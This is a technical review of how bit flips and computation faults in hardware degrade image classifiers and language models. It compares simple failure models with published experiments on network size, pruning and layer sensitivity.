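With a billion harmful bits, about 10% of copies fail at a fault rate of 10⁻¹⁰, 63% at 10⁻⁹ and nearly 100% at 10⁻⁸. The share of failed copies follows a steep S-shaped curve when the fault rate is plotted on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the curve is steepest at zero and then flattens, because later faults increasingly hit copies that have already failed. The fault rate has to rise 22-fold to take the share of failed copies from 10% to 90%, regardless of the number of harmful bits.

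In a margin model, by contrast, no single flip matters much, but many small errors add up until they exceed the gap between the two highest scores. Bacellar and colleagues derived a formula for integer weights in which the variance of the error in a neuron's total is almost proportional to p when faults are rare. If the error in the gap between the scores follows a bell curve whose variance scales the same way, its standard deviation is almost proportional to √p.

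If the gap is four standard deviations wide, about 0.003% of answers change. Four times as many faults double the standard deviation, so the gap is now two standard deviations wide and about 2.3% of answers change, roughly 700 times as many. Another fourfold increase in faults brings the share to 16%. After that the share grows more slowly, because with two classes even overwhelming noise changes only half of the answers.

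Each model in the table is set to give a 1% failure rate at the same fault rate, and then the number of faults is varied.

| Fault rate, relative to the rate that causes 1% failures | Proportional | Single-hit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 3.9% | 12% |
| 16 | 16% | 15% | 28% |
| 64 | 64% | 47% | 39% |

The proportional and single-hit models are almost identical at low fault rates. On a log-log plot, both start with a slope of 1, while the margin model starts with a much steeper slope. The start of the decline is therefore the best place to distinguish the margin model from the other two, although it looks flat on most published graphs.

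### An 8-bit image classifier

Stutz and colleagues published figures detailed enough to test all three models. Their network sorts small colour photographs into ten classes and has about 5.5 million weights, stored as 8-bit integers. At each bit error rate, they tried 50 random patterns of flipped bits and reported the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of photographs the network misclassified. With no flipped bits, it misclassified 4.36%.

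The next table compares the measured loss with the three models, each adjusted to match the measurement at a fault rate of 0.1%. The margin model is also scaled so that its maximum loss reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

| Bit error rate | Measured loss (points) | Proportional | Single-hit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.05% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
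| 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 20.4 | 10 | 9.6 | 27 |
| 1% | 68.3 | 20 | 18 | 41 |
| 1.5% | 83.0 | 30 | 26 | 48 |

No model fits the whole curve. The proportional and single-hit models fit well up to a fault rate of 0.1% but fail to account for most of the collapse in accuracy. When the fault rate rose fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, the accuracy loss grew tenfold. Doubling the rate again, to 1%, more than tripled the loss. Faults in this network evidently worsen each other's effects, as the margin model assumes.

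The margin model predicts almost no loss at the lowest rates because it gives every photograph the same gap. Some photographs have very narrow gaps, and a little noise can change the network's answers for them. The model also underestimates the final collapse. It adds noise to the scores but leaves the correct signal at full strength, and heavy damage probably weakens that signal too.

The spread in error across the 50 patterns is further evidence that single flips did not cause the loss. At a fault rate of 0.5%, the network got 24.8% of photographs wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The standard deviation would have been about 36 points if some copies had been intact and the rest at chance level, so the copies were all getting worse together. Each copy had about 220,000 flipped bits, so a single ruinous flip had many chances to occur.

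The same network collapsed at a much lower fault rate when all its layers shared one range of weight values. It misclassified 10.7% of photographs at a fault rate of 0.01% and 86% at 0.05%. With a number format that gave each layer its own range, the fault rate had to reach about 1.5%, 30 times the rate with a shared range, to cause as many errors. In both cases, the accuracy loss grew faster than the number of faults.

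### The random-flip scan of OPT-125M

The language model OPT-125M also had its weights stored as 8-bit integers, but the damage varied widely between its copies. In the scan that *Rotated Robustness* describes, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, most of the 500 copies stayed close to the normal perplexity of about 25, but 26 collapsed, with the worst reaching 6,442.

We can use the single-hit model to estimate H, the number of harmful bits, from this failure rate. If 5.2% of copies fail, Hp is about 0.053, which makes H about 180. The flips could land on any of nearly 700 million bits, so about one bit in 4 million would be harmful.

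This estimate relies on the finding that a single flip could reproduce the collapse in representative cases. One such flip raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. In the traced cases, the damaged weight multiplied an activation with a magnitude of about 6, while most neighbouring activations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The same change in a weight therefore caused an error at least 30 times as large as it would have with most of those neighbours, which helps explain how a limited error in an 8-bit number could ruin the model.

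A scan at one fault rate can't confirm the shape of the curve. The single-hit model predicts that about 0.5% of copies would fail at a tenth of this rate and 41% at ten times it. At the higher rate, small errors might also add up, as they did in the image classifier.

*Rotated Robustness* also tests four larger language models, with 1,000 trials each at the same rate. Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials and Llama-2-7B in 0.1% (one trial), although both had about 15.6 million flips per trial, so the total number of flips is a poor predictor of the risk. If a single flip caused each failure, Qwen2.5-7B has far more harmful bits than Llama-2-7B.

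The average is a poor summary of results like these. Perplexity has no upper limit, so the worst OPT-125M trial would by itself raise the mean over all 500 trials by about 13, half the normal perplexity. Mean accuracy, by contrast, hides rare collapses.

### How averaging turns steps into a slope

As a memory chip's voltage drops, the chip keeps its old faults and gains new ones. Under the single-hit model, the accuracy of a network stored on the chip stays level until the first harmful bit fails, then falls straight to chance.

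This step occurs at a different fault rate on each chip because the weak cells are in different places. With a billion harmful bits, one chip in ten has failed by the time the fault rate reaches 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, half have failed by 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and nine in ten by 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. Averaging over thousands of chips therefore gives a smooth curve, even though the accuracy of each chip drops in a step.

Real hardware can show the same split. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) disturbed a small AI chip with electromagnetic pulses and measured its accuracy on 512 photographs. Of 256 trials with ResNet-50, 48 crashed. Accuracy stayed within a point of its normal 78% in 122 trials and fell to 2–3% in 79. Only seven trials scored in between. The average across the unharmed and collapsed trials is about 48%, but hardly any trial scored close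 to that.

VGG-11, another classifier on the same chip, gave intermediate scores in 41 of the 153 trials that didn't crash. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that its large final layers reduce the damage, but they could not locate the faults. A pulse may flip many bits at once, or corrupt instructions instead of weights, so these trials don't show how many harmful bits either network has.

Averaging over inputs also smooths the curve. The network's answer for a given photograph is either right or wrong, and it changes at a particular level of damage. The accuracy of one damaged copy averages thousands of these steps, so a smooth curve for a single copy suggests that margins vary widely across inputs. The mean accuracy of many copies can fall smoothly even if each copy collapses suddenly.

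### Floating-point networks and the single-hit model

Bacellar and colleagues use the term "cliff-edge" to describe how floating-point networks fail at a fault rate of about 10⁻⁵. Their graphs show averages on a logarithmic axis. The single-hit model produces a curve of the same shape without any sudden rise in the average damage per fault.

A rough test of the model requires no fitted parameters. Suppose every weight has exactly one harmful bit, the highest exponent bit, so H equals the number of weights. For a digit classifier with 200,000 weights, the model predicts that 2% of copies fail at a fault rate of 10⁻⁷, 18% at 10⁻⁶ and 86% at 10⁻⁵, which agrees well with the reported collapse.

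The same calculation roughly matches the results that Ko and colleagues obtained with much larger networks:

| Network | Approximate number of weights | Predicted share of ruined copies | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 2.5% at 10⁻⁹, 92% at 10⁻⁷ | Almost no loss at 10⁻⁹, most runs near zero at 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 55% at 10⁻¹⁰, over 99.9% at 10⁻⁹ | Noticeable loss at 10⁻¹⁰, every trial at chance level at 10⁻⁹ |

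The agreement shouldn't be overinterpreted, because H is approximate. Some flips in the highest exponent bit do no visible harm, and faults in activations would add to the number of harmful bits. But a modest error in H makes little difference on this scale. If only half of the weights had a harmful bit, as Hong and colleagues estimated for their image classifiers, the predicted percentages would occur at twice the fault rate.

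Isolated, independent faults would be enough to make these networks collapse within a tenfold to hundredfold rise in the fault rate, without redundancy running out or faults reinforcing each other. The 8-bit image classifier does need an explanation of that kind, because its accuracy loss grew faster than the number of faults.

### Maths answers and code in damaged language models

Wen and colleagues studied the wrong outputs a language model produces as more of its weight bits flip. They sorted them into four types: faulty logic in otherwise normal text, drift between languages, text that stops too early, and strings of malformed or repeated tokens.

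On competition maths problems, faulty logic was the main failure at the lowest fault rates. As the rate rose, more outputs drifted between languages or stopped early, and at high rates malformed tokens became the main failure. Programming problems had almost no such middle stage. Faulty logic dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, and above that rate malformed tokens made up 100% of the corrupted outputs.

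These percentages measure the mix of failures, not accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the three curves. Still, single hits could explain a takeover of this kind. Suppose a model has ten mildly harmful bits, which spoil its reasoning, for every severely harmful bit, which turns its output into nonsense whatever else has gone wrong. At an average of 0.01 severe hits per copy, nonsense makes up about 10% of corrupted outputs. The share is only 14% at 0.1 severe hits, but it rises to 63% at one and practically 100% at ten.

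The code models had between 1 billion and 8 billion weights. If each weight had one severely harmful bit, a copy would average 1 to 8 severe hits at a fault rate of 10⁻⁹ and 10 to 80 at 10⁻⁸. The switch occurred at about these rates. It looks abrupt because the 22-fold range of a single-hit transition takes up only a sixth of a logarithmic axis running from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴.

Wen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to the strict syntax of code, and say that maths allows flexible interpretation and partial credit. Syntax may well matter, but partial credit can't explain a difference in their scores, because on both tasks they counted only whether an answer was correct. They also used different models for the two tasks. The maths models were trained to write out long chains of reasoning, which gives them more room to change language or stop early. Testing the same models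 on both tasks would show how much the task itself contributes.

Some of the errors in the early "stage" may not come from hardware faults. At a rate of 10⁻¹² flips per bit, about nine in ten copies of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights have no flipped bits, so any faulty reasoning from those copies is a mistake the model makes even without faults.

### Levelling off at chance level

Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, tested a small digit reader and MobileNetV2, a classifier for colour photographs, both with 8-bit weights and ten classes. Before each pass through the network, they randomly chose a set number of bits from its inputs, weights, biases, running totals and outputs, then flipped them during the pass. As they raised that number, accuracy fell and then levelled off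 at 10%.

Levelling off at chance doesn't favour any of the three models, since a network that has lost all useful information has no more accuracy to lose. How accuracy begins to fall would be more informative, but here each pass had new faults, so every point on the curve averages many differently damaged networks. A few severe failures could give the same mean as many small errors.

Vinck and colleagues also injected faults into one kind of value at a time. At the same fault rate, the network was more sensitive to faults in the 32-bit biases and running totals, where a flip in a high bit causes a huge error, than to faults in the 8-bit values. The loss may come mainly from single faults in the 32-bit values and from accumulated faults in the 8-bit values, in which case the overall curve combines both effects.

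The bit error rate at which accuracy stops falling varies a good deal between networks. The 8-bit classifier that Stutz and colleagues tested was nearly at chance level at 1.5%. In *SANAI* (2026), an unprotected 8-bit ResNet-18 had fallen to chance level by 8%. Bacellar and colleagues tested networks built from small tables of bits, and these reached chance level only at 50%, where a stored bit is as likely to be wrong as right and so carries no information.

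Some of those table networks regained accuracy when the fault rate rose above 50%. In a two-layer network, flipping every stored bit inverts both the first layer's outputs and the second layer's tables. If a second-layer table stores opposite values at opposite addresses, the two inversions cancel and its output is correct. Real memory is unlikely to fail this way, but the recovery shows that more faults don't always lower accuracy.

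### When "exponential" is the right word

Memory faults grow exponentially as voltage falls over a short range. If the loss of accuracy is proportional to the fault rate, the early loss also grows exponentially as the voltage drops.

In the single-hit model, the share of intact copies, e^(−Hp), decays exponentially as the fault rate rises. The average loss is better described as saturating than as exponential, because each further fault adds less to it.

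If the loss grew exponentially with the fault rate, each equal addition to the rate would multiply the loss by the same factor. In the classifier that Stutz and colleagues tested, raising the rate from 0.5% to 1% multiplied the loss by 3.3, but raising it from 1% to 1.5% multiplied it by only 1.2. The proportional, single-hit and margin models don't give exponential growth either.

A fault rate is a threshold if accuracy falls little below it and a great deal just above it. An error-correcting code that can repair a limited number of flips produces nearly this pattern. With such a code hidden in its weights, the ResNet-18 in *SANAI* stayed near 95% accuracy until the bit error rate approached 20%, the limit of the code. The unprotected classifier of Stutz and colleagues lost accuracy more gradually, over roughly a factor of ten in the fault rate. Under the single-hit model, a single chip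 can also have a sharp threshold, but it is a poor guide to the next chip's threshold.

### Measurements that would separate the models

The most useful addition to published results would be the score of every damaged copy at every fault rate. These scores would show whether the copies decline together, collapse one by one, or do a mixture of both. The standard deviation is often enough to tell the first two patterns apart, as it was for the 8-bit image classifier, but it may not reveal a mixture.

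Detecting rare collapses takes many trials. If 5.2% of copies fail, as in the OPT-125M scan, a set of ten trials has a 59% chance of containing no failure, and a set of 50 has a 7% chance. Wen and colleagues averaged ten trials per setting. If only 0.1% of copies fail, even a set of 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of containing no failure.

The tested fault rates also need to be close together. If they are ten times apart, a single-hit transition can look like a jump from nearly all copies working to nearly all ruined. Testing three or four rates within each factor of ten would show whether the loss initially doubles when the fault rate doubles, or grows much faster.

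Researchers could add faults to one copy of a network one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and record both its answers and the gap between its top two scores on each input. If single faults cause the loss, the gaps will barely change until one flip makes many answers wrong at once. If small errors accumulate instead, the gaps will shrink well before accuracy falls.

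## Whether larger networks tolerate more faults

A larger network has more redundancy, so each fault should do less harm. But it also has more bits that can flip and more operations that can go wrong, so it should have more faults. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which effect is larger, partly because some test every network with the same number of flips and others use the same bit error rate.

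### Equal counts and equal rates

Suppose a small network has 1 billion bits, and flipping any one of 100 harmful bits ruins it. A larger network has ten times as many bits but only three times as many harmful ones. If a million random bits flip in each network, the small one averages 0.1 harmful flips and the large one 0.03, so the large network looks safer. If every bit instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, the averages are 0.1 and 0.3, and the large network looks more fragile.

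Real memory is closer to having a fixed fault rate per bit than a fixed number of faults, because a larger memory contains more weak cells and is hit by more particles. At a fixed rate, a larger network is safer only if it has fewer bits whose flips harm accuracy, not just a smaller proportion of them.

A widely spaced comparison of language models shows how much this matters. In a study of deliberate faults, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that after 5,000 flips a model with 1.5 billion weights had an accuracy of 0.048, while one with 70 billion weights had 0.584. With 16-bit weights, 5,000 flips amount to

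5,000 / (1.5 × 10⁹ × 16) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁷

of the smaller model's bits, but only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ of the larger model's. The larger model would need about 233,000 flips to have the same share of wrong bits. The result suggests that a given number of flips does less damage in a larger model, but it doesn't show that a larger model would do better in equally unreliable memory.

### Five image classifiers of different sizes

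The undervolting experiment with five image classifiers points the other way. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* reports that networks with more parameters, such as ResNet-50 and Inception, were relatively more vulnerable. But the five networks differ in much more than size:

| Network | Parameters (MB) | Layers | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Accuracy at normal voltage |
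|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 233.2 | 8 | 2 | 227 × 227 | 92.5% |
| Inception | 107.3 | 22 | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | 65.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 102.5 | 50 | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | 68.8% |
| VGGNet | 8.7 | 6 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 86% |
| GoogleNet | 6.6 | 21 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 91% |

AlexNet has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50 or Inception, the two networks that the study singles out as vulnerable. Both of those networks classify inputs into 1,000 classes, so a random guess is almost always wrong. If faults replaced half of all answers with guesses, ResNet-50's accuracy would fall from 68.8% to about 34%, while AlexNet's would fall only from 92.5% to about 71%. More classes also mean more wrong answers that could overtake the right one.

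The task can greatly affect how much accuracy a network loses to faults, even among networks of the same type. *SANAI* reports tests of two unprotected 8-bit ResNet-18 classifiers of nearly the same size, with a bit error rate of 1% in the layers exposed to faults. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 87.5% on a ten-class task, but from 76.1% to 0.2% on a 1,000-class task.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of exposure in the undervolting experiment, because the low voltage affected the arithmetic but not the separate memory chip that held the weights. Exposure there depends on how many multiplications a network performs. ResNet-50 performs roughly 4 billion per photograph and AlexNet roughly 0.7 billion. This is because ResNet-50 applies each weight at many positions in the image, whereas most of AlexNet's weights are in its final layers, where each is used in one multiplication. The experiment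 may therefore show that networks with more operations are more vulnerable, but the networks also performed different tasks, which could produce the same ranking.

### Pruned networks

Pruning removes the least important weights or channels from a trained network. Comparing the full and pruned versions gives a closer comparison because the task stays the same. In the undervolting study, a pruned VGGNet lost more accuracy at low voltage than the full version. The chip also stopped responding at 555 millivolts when it ran the pruned network, compared with 540 for the full one. This difference suggests that the two versions put different demands on the chip, so they may not have had the same number of faults at the same voltage.

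Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues avoided that problem by flipping bits one at a time in their networks for labelling driving scenes. In the ReLU network, a flip changed the labels of 4.21% of pixels on average before pruning and 6.16% after. The average rose from 2.30% to 3.36% in the network with a simplified sigmoid, and only from 2.55% to 2.87% in the ordinary sigmoid network, which had lost the fewest weights. They conclude that pruning removes redundancy and suggest that training larger, sparser models could improve resilience.

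These averages describe the harm from one flip, but a pruned network has fewer bits to flip. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) notes that, among similar networks, a smaller model usually occupies less of the chip, so particles hit it less often. In the ReLU network, each flip does 1.46 times as much harm after pruning (6.16/4.21), so pruning lowers the total expected harm at a fixed bit error rate if it leaves less than about 68% of the original bits. This assumes that flips are rare enough for their effects to add up.

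Pruning can also raise the average harm per flip without making any weight more important. If a third of a network's bits are harmless and pruning removes exactly those bits, the average for the rest rises by half, although the network is no more fragile. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* gives a related explanation, that pruning removed channels whose parameters were mostly close to zero and so left a larger proportion of parameters with a magnitude between 1 and 2. In that range, a flip in the highest exponent bit produces an infinity or a NaN.

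Pruning did not clearly reduce fault tolerance in a test that compared networks with equal percentages of faulty weights. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained small digit-recognition networks on both ordinary and deliberately altered images. They pruned up to 80% of the weights, retrained the networks, and then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero to imitate permanent faults. They averaged each result over five runs.

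| Weights pruned | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with 40% of remaining weights at zero | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% | 31.1 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% | 13.8 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% | 7.0 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% | 17.0 |

The moderately pruned networks did best, but the unpruned ones varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. When 80% of the remaining weights were set to zero, every version performed close to chance.

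The number of faults was a percentage of the remaining weights, so the most heavily pruned network had only a fifth as many faults as the full one. With equal numbers of faults, it would probably have done much worse. Setting a weight to zero is also a mild fault, because it can't produce the enormous values that cause many floating-point failures.

### Language models at equal fault rates

*SANAI* contains one of the widest comparisons of language models at fixed bit error rates, covering 8-bit integer models with 82 million to 13 billion weights. The table gives the perplexity of six of these models without protection against random bit flips, averaged over three trials and capped at 1 million.

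| Model | Weights | No faults | 1% of bits wrong | 8% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 42.9 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 13.7 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.4 | 220,000 | 580,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 7.7 | 3,900 | 410,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 8.0 | 390 | 67,000 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 6.2 | 380 | 7,800 |

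Perplexity was generally less extreme in the larger models, but none of them remained useful. Where accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions was also measured, it was at chance level, between 24% and 26%, at every fault rate above zero. The lowest of these rates was a bit error rate of 1%, at which about one 8-bit weight in 13 contains a flip. This is too high to show where each model begins to fail.

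The number format also changed with size. Models below 7 billion weights had one scale for each whole weight matrix, while the larger models had a separate scale for each output channel. The biggest improvement in the table, between 3 billion and 7 billion weights, coincides with that change. The 8-bit image classifier that Stutz and colleagues tested made the same number of mistakes with about 30 times as many faults when each layer had its own range. Finer scales could therefore account for much of the apparent benefit of size.

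At a bit-flip rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, where most copies still work, a larger model does not necessarily have more harmful bits. If single flips caused the failures, the random-flip trials in *Rotated Robustness* imply about 180 harmful bits in OPT-125M, about 115 in Qwen2.5-7B and about 3 in Llama-2-7B, although the two 7B models each have some 75 times as many exposed bits as OPT-125M. The Llama-2-7B estimate rests on one failure in 1,000 trials, so the true number could plausibly be anything from nearly zero to about 20. Even 20 would be far below the figure for Qwen2.5-7B, which is almost the same size, so something other than size must make a large difference.

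Wen and colleagues tested much lower fault rates and found that some larger models began to lose performance before smaller ones as the rate rose. Several small models continued to solve some problems over a wider range of rates. They conclude that size alone doesn't determine robustness, and that baseline ability, architecture and the organisation of the weights may also matter.

The experiment would have difficulty detecting the effect of size alone, because each fault rate it tested was ten times the last. If harmful bits make up the same share of every model, a model with 7 billion weights should fail at a fault rate only about 4.7 times lower than one with 1.5 billion. Solving at least some problems also doesn't show that a model has kept most of its original score, since a small model can still solve some after losing much of its ability.

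The same issue arises for faults in computation, except that the number of operations matters instead of the number of stored bits. Chai and colleagues gave small and large models the same number of random faults per run and found that the effect of size differed between model families. Llama-3.2-3B was 14.63% more vulnerable than Llama-3.2-1B. It also has 2.6 times as many weights and performs roughly that many times more multiplications per token. If faults are rare and occur at a fixed rate per operation, the larger model's risk would therefore be about three times that of the smaller one.

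### Models that use only some of their weights

A mixture-of-experts model adds a lot of memory without adding as much computation. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 41.9 billion weights, with Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion. A weight flip during prompt processing did less harm on average in the mixture-of-experts model, because it often landed in an idle expert.

Phi-3.5-MoE has 11 times as many weights, so at a fixed bit error rate it would have 11 times as many flips. Its losses in the table are scaled up to match, assuming that each flip does the same average harm.

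| Test | Phi-3.5-mini, one flip | Phi-3.5-MoE, one flip | Phi-3.5-MoE, 11 flips (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1.38 points | 0.66 points | 7.3 points |
| BoolQ | 2.33 points | 1.50 points | 16.5 points |

At a fixed rate of flips per bit, the larger model's apparent advantage becomes a disadvantage. Idle experts make a random flip less likely to matter, but they don't reduce the number of flips in the experts the model uses. To be safer, the larger model would need an average loss per flip less than one-eleventh of the smaller model's.

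Computation faults gave mixed results. On BoolQ, a fault during prompt processing lowered the mixture-of-experts model's score by 2.06 points and the smaller model's by 1.29, but a fault during the first token lowered the mixture-of-experts model's score by 3.87 points and the smaller model's by 4.65. Mixture-of-experts models also have a weak point that other models lack, a *router* that chooses which experts to use. Huang and colleagues found that one error there could change the choice and severely reduce performance. The router contains less than 0.1% of the weights, so a random weight flip rarely lands in it.

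### Language models trained with faults

*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence that size can help a network tolerate faults. The researchers trained thousands of language models, with 8 million to 930 million weights, on simulated faulty hardware and tested each model at the fault rate used in its training. The fault rate was the same for models of every size, so larger models had more faults.

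The proposed hardware computes long sums of products and checks the running total after every four by comparing remainders. For example, 12 × 15 = 180. Divided by 7, the numbers 12 and 15 leave remainders of 5 and 1, which multiply to 5, and 180 also leaves 5. If a fault flips the bit worth 64, the product becomes 244, which leaves 6, so the chip detects the error. It then discards the latest four products and continues from the previous total.

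McCourt and colleagues simulated only the outcome of this process. They dropped each block of four products with probability p, using 17 values of p from 0 to 0.2. At p = 0.2, a sum of 512 products loses about 26 of its 128 blocks. They used a new random pattern for every sequence of text so that the models could not learn to work around particular faulty blocks. Faults affected only the large matrix multiplications, which make up more than 99% of the arithmetic in large models.

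To measure what faults cost, McCourt and colleagues ask how large an ordinary model on perfect hardware would have to be to perform equally well. That size, η, satisfies

L(0, η, D) = L(p, N, D)

where L is the model's prediction error on new text, N is its number of weights and D is the number of tokens it trained on. The retained capacity is η/N. If a fault-trained model with 400 million weights only matches an ordinary one with 100 million, for example, its retained capacity is 25%.

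They then fitted a formula to the prediction errors at each fault rate:

L = E + e^(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²) + e^(β₀ − β₁d)

Here n is ln(N/N₀) and d is ln(D/D₀), with N₀ and D₀ both set to 40 million. E is the lowest error achievable with any model size and amount of data. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the training data grows. Models without faults follow the standard version, in which α₂ is zero. With faults, α₁ is smaller, so extra weights initially help less, but α₂ is positive, so each increase in size helps more than the one before.

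If training data is unlimited and faults don't change E, the two equations give

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where c₀ comes from the change in α₀, c₁ is 1 − α₁(p)/α₁(0), and c₂ is α₂(p)/α₁(0). This is a parabola, so retained capacity falls with size, reaches a minimum at N₀ · e^(c₁/2c₂) weights, and then recovers. With the invented values c₀ = 0.7, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.05, it looks like this:

| Weights | Retained capacity |
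|---|---|
| 40 million | 50% |
| 300 million | 41% |
| 2.2 billion | 50% |
| 16 billion | 90% |
| 44 billion | 142% |

The last row would mean that faults make a model more capable, so the formula can't hold at every size.

McCourt and colleagues observed both the fall and the recovery in their experiments. The recovery also appears in the measured errors after they subtract the part due to limited training data, and the standard formula without α₂ fits the faulty models badly. But they trained the six largest sizes on at most 20 tokens per weight, compared with up to 320 for the smaller ones, so their estimate for unlimited data is less direct at the sizes that matter most for the recovery. Fault-trained models also needed more data to reach a given performance, and the extra data needed grew with the fault rate.

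The benefit of size may depend on how severe the faults are. At low fault rates, α₂ increased as α₁ decreased. At high rates, α₂ stopped rising while α₁ kept falling, which McCourt and colleagues compare to a repair process that becomes overwhelmed.

They suggest that the models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code, in which redundancy stays a fixed fraction of the whole as the code grows. Simple repetition would need ever more copies, so they would expect retained capacity to keep shrinking towards zero. The recovery fits their suggestion, but they did not identify such a code. Wider layers might also average out missing products better. The experiment increased width and depth together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

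McCourt and colleagues trained models without faults, each with 50 million weights, on different amounts of text and then introduced faults. At high enough fault rates, more training could make performance worse. The faults spread the models' predictions over too many tokens and scrambled the scores in ways that no simple rescaling could undo. McCourt and colleagues think longer training may leave these models more dependent on a few outsized weights. Models trained with faults, by contrast, lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training. All of the models were the same size, so the test doesn't show whether larger models trained without faults are more fragile.

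The faults were also mild compared with arbitrary bit flips. Removing four products from a long sum usually changes it modestly, whereas a flipped exponent bit can make one product larger than all the others combined. The simulation leaves out errors that pass the remainder check, such as multiples of 7 in the example above, and assumes the stored weights are intact. Tolerating the loss of up to a fifth of the products is therefore not comparable to tolerating a bit error rate of 20%.

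McCourt and colleagues are interested in models with around 100 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the largest they trained. At that scale, retained capacity depends on whether faults raise E, the lowest achievable error. If faults raise it, a fault-free model of some fixed size will eventually match even the largest faulty one, after which η stops growing and retained capacity falls in proportion to 1/N. If E hardly changes, retained capacity could level off near 100%. The tested models were too far from E to distinguish these cases, so the researchers assumed the same E at every fault rate. They estimate that an experiment large enough to distinguish them would take about 100 million GPU-hours.

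### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would compare networks of different sizes from one family, all performing the same task with the same number format and the same number of weights sharing each scale. It would set a fault rate per stored bit for memory and per operation for arithmetic, then report how many faults each network had. It would also test the same networks with equal numbers of faults, to separate the harm from each fault from the effect of having more of them.

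Network size needs a narrower definition. The analysis by Bacellar and colleagues favours networks with few layers and few connections per neuron, so adding layers could have the opposite effect to adding neurons to existing layers. An experiment could vary width, depth and connection density one at a time. The amount of training also matters, given how ordinary models responded to it.

A larger network could lose less accuracy on average but collapse more often, so the spread across damaged copies matters here too. The results should also give the final accuracy, because a larger network can lose more accuracy than a smaller one and still be the better choice for the same unreliable hardware. With one flipped weight during prompt processing, Phi-3.5-MoE scored 89.77% on ARC, while Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.20% with no faults.

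## Which layers and stored values are most sensitive

Experiments have found that faults in early layers do the most harm in some networks, while faults near the output do the most harm in others. Early faults should be worse if the network amplifies errors, because those errors pass through the most layers before reaching the output. Faults near the output should be worse if later layers correct errors.

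### Early and late blocks in language models

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an *attention* part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each token separately. Huang and colleagues flipped the same bit at the same position in one block at a time while the model generated its first token. On the ARC science questions, Phi's accuracy was 81.26% to 82.21% with a fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and 80.16% to 80.39% with a fault in one of the last three. DeepSeek and Gemma also did worst with faults in their final three or four blocks.

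Phi scored 85.20% without faults. Faults in early and middle layers lowered its score by 3.0 to 3.9 points, more than half the loss from faults in late layers, which lowered it by 4.8 to 5.0 points.

Phi's accuracy is nearly the same whichever of the first 29 blocks an error occurs in, which suggests that most blocks neither shrink nor amplify errors much. Huang and colleagues say that activation functions and residual connections in later blocks pull corrupted values back towards normal, and that an error in the last few blocks reaches the output before this can happen. But steady correction would affect early and late errors very differently. If every block removed 20% of an error, an error from block 1 would shrink to about a thousandth of its size by the end of the stack, while one from block 29 would keep half.

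Chai and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Llama-3.2-3B when they flipped bits in GPU instructions. The first layer had an error rate of almost 30%, and the rate dropped quickly in deeper layers. The first layers of two GPT-2 models were also among their most vulnerable, along with several scattered deeper layers. In two Qwen3 models, most layers had error rates below 5%, with isolated peaks in later layers.

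Some of those peaks may be due to chance. In a similar experiment, Chai and colleagues saw only 200 wrong outputs in 18,000 runs across the six models. At that rate, the 5,000 runs per model in the layer comparison would yield about 56 wrong outputs, or about two per layer in a model with 28 layers. The first layer's sensitivity is more likely to be real, because it appeared in three models and Lad and colleagues also found that interfering with that layer was catastrophic.

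### Projections that lengthen or shorten a list

The feed-forward part of a block first multiplies its input by a matrix, the *up-projection*, which produces a longer list of numbers. A second matrix, the *down-projection*, returns the list to its original length. Huang and colleagues give the original length in Phi as 3,072 and the longer one as 16,384.

One study compared the parts of the last block by injecting computation faults during the first token on BoolQ. Faults in the up-projection did the least harm, and those in the down-projection did the most. The middle column of the table below gives the accuracy with faults at random places in the whole model.

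| Model | No fault | Random location | Down-projection, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.00% | 79.35% | 76.78% |
| DeepSeek | 82.13% | 77.75% | 72.13% |
| Gemma | 85.01% | 81.30% | 74.58% |

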